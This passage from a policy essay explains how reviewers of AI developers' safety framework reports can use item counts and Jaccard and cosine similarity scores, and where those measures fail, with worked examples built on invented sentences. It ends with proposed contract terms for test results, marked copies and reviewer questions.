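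In 2020, the SEC began requiring companies with risk sections longer than 15 pages to include a summary of no more than two pages. It also told companies to put risks that could apply to any company at the end, under a separate heading. A contract that requires a safety framework could adopt the second rule. The developer could write as much as it liked about its commitment to safety in a general section, but nothing there would count towards a required element.

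### Two simple tests of the text

A reviewer can count specific items by hand or with free software. The table shows two counts for each of three invented sentences. The first count uses the seven categories in Hope and colleagues' study, and the second adds model names and quantities from tests, which a framework reviewer would care about.

| Sentence | Words | Seven categories | With models and test quantities |
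|---|---|---|---|
| We test our models thoroughly before release and apply appropriate safeguards when risks are significant. | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| In August 2027, Heron 5's filters stopped 91 percent of Marlow's 400 test attacks. | 14 | 3, or 21 per 100 words | 5, or 36 per 100 words |
| Marlow, founded in Denver on 3 May 2019, spent $40 million on safety in 2026. | 15 | 5, or 33 per 100 words | 5, or 33 per 100 words |

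The count correctly scores the first sentence as empty. But the original version ranks the third above the second, even though the third doesn't address whether any safeguard works. Adding model names and test quantities to the count reverses that order, but only narrowly. The count also can't detect a false number. When Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate 94 risk sections, the students' ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough for studying thousands of companies, but not precise enough to judge a single company.

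The other test measures how similar two texts are. The simplest version, the Jaccard score, divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A score of 1 means they use the same words, and 0 means they share none. Suppose last year's framework contained the sentence "We will not supply a model until its safeguards pass."

| This year's sentence | Shared words | Score |
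|---|---|---|
| We will not supply a model until its safeguards pass. | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| We will not usually supply a model until its safeguards pass. | 10 of 11 | 0.91 |
| Marlow delivers no model before all safeguards have passed. | 2 of 17 | 0.12 |

One added word removes the promise from the second sentence, which still scores 0.91, while the third keeps the promise but looks almost entirely new. Brown and Tucker's cosine measure has the same problem. It treats each text as a list of word counts, multiplies the two counts for each word, adds the results, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths (the square root of the sum of their squared counts). The second sentence scores 10/√(10 × 11), or 0.95, and the third scores 2/√(10 × 9), or 0.21.

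A similarity score is therefore a poor way to judge a framework, so a reviewer should read the marked copy instead. The score is more useful for reports, where a high score after an eventful quarter is a reason to look closer. The companies in these studies wrote before chatbots existed, but a developer could now defeat the score in a minute by having its own model reword last year's report. If an agency made either score an acceptance criterion, developers would write to get a good score. Reviewers should use the tests privately to decide which passages to read first.

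### Terms for the contract

The remedies fit into a short set of terms. The officer has 15 working days to decide on a model report, and the periods leave time for questions before that deadline. The ten-point trigger is only an example.

> For each test result, the Contractor shall give the model version, test, dates, score and threshold. With each report, it shall deliver a copy marked to show every change from the previous one. If the Contractor has supplied a new model or had an incident, or if a threshold score has moved by more than ten percentage points, it shall list the related passages it left unchanged and give its evidence that each is still correct. The Technical Reviewer shall send any questions in writing within seven working days. The Contractor shall answer in writing within five, and its answers form part of the report. If an element does not apply to the model, the Contractor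 may answer in 50 words or fewer, citing the record that supports the answer.

The fourth term depends on the agency. If the reviewer has no questions for three quarters in a row, the officer should find out whether the reports were that good or nobody read them. At each yearly renewal, the officer and reviewer can also go through the list and drop the routine items that neither has used. They should keep any commitment that applies only when a model crosses a threshold, because a year without an entry may mean that no model has crossed it.
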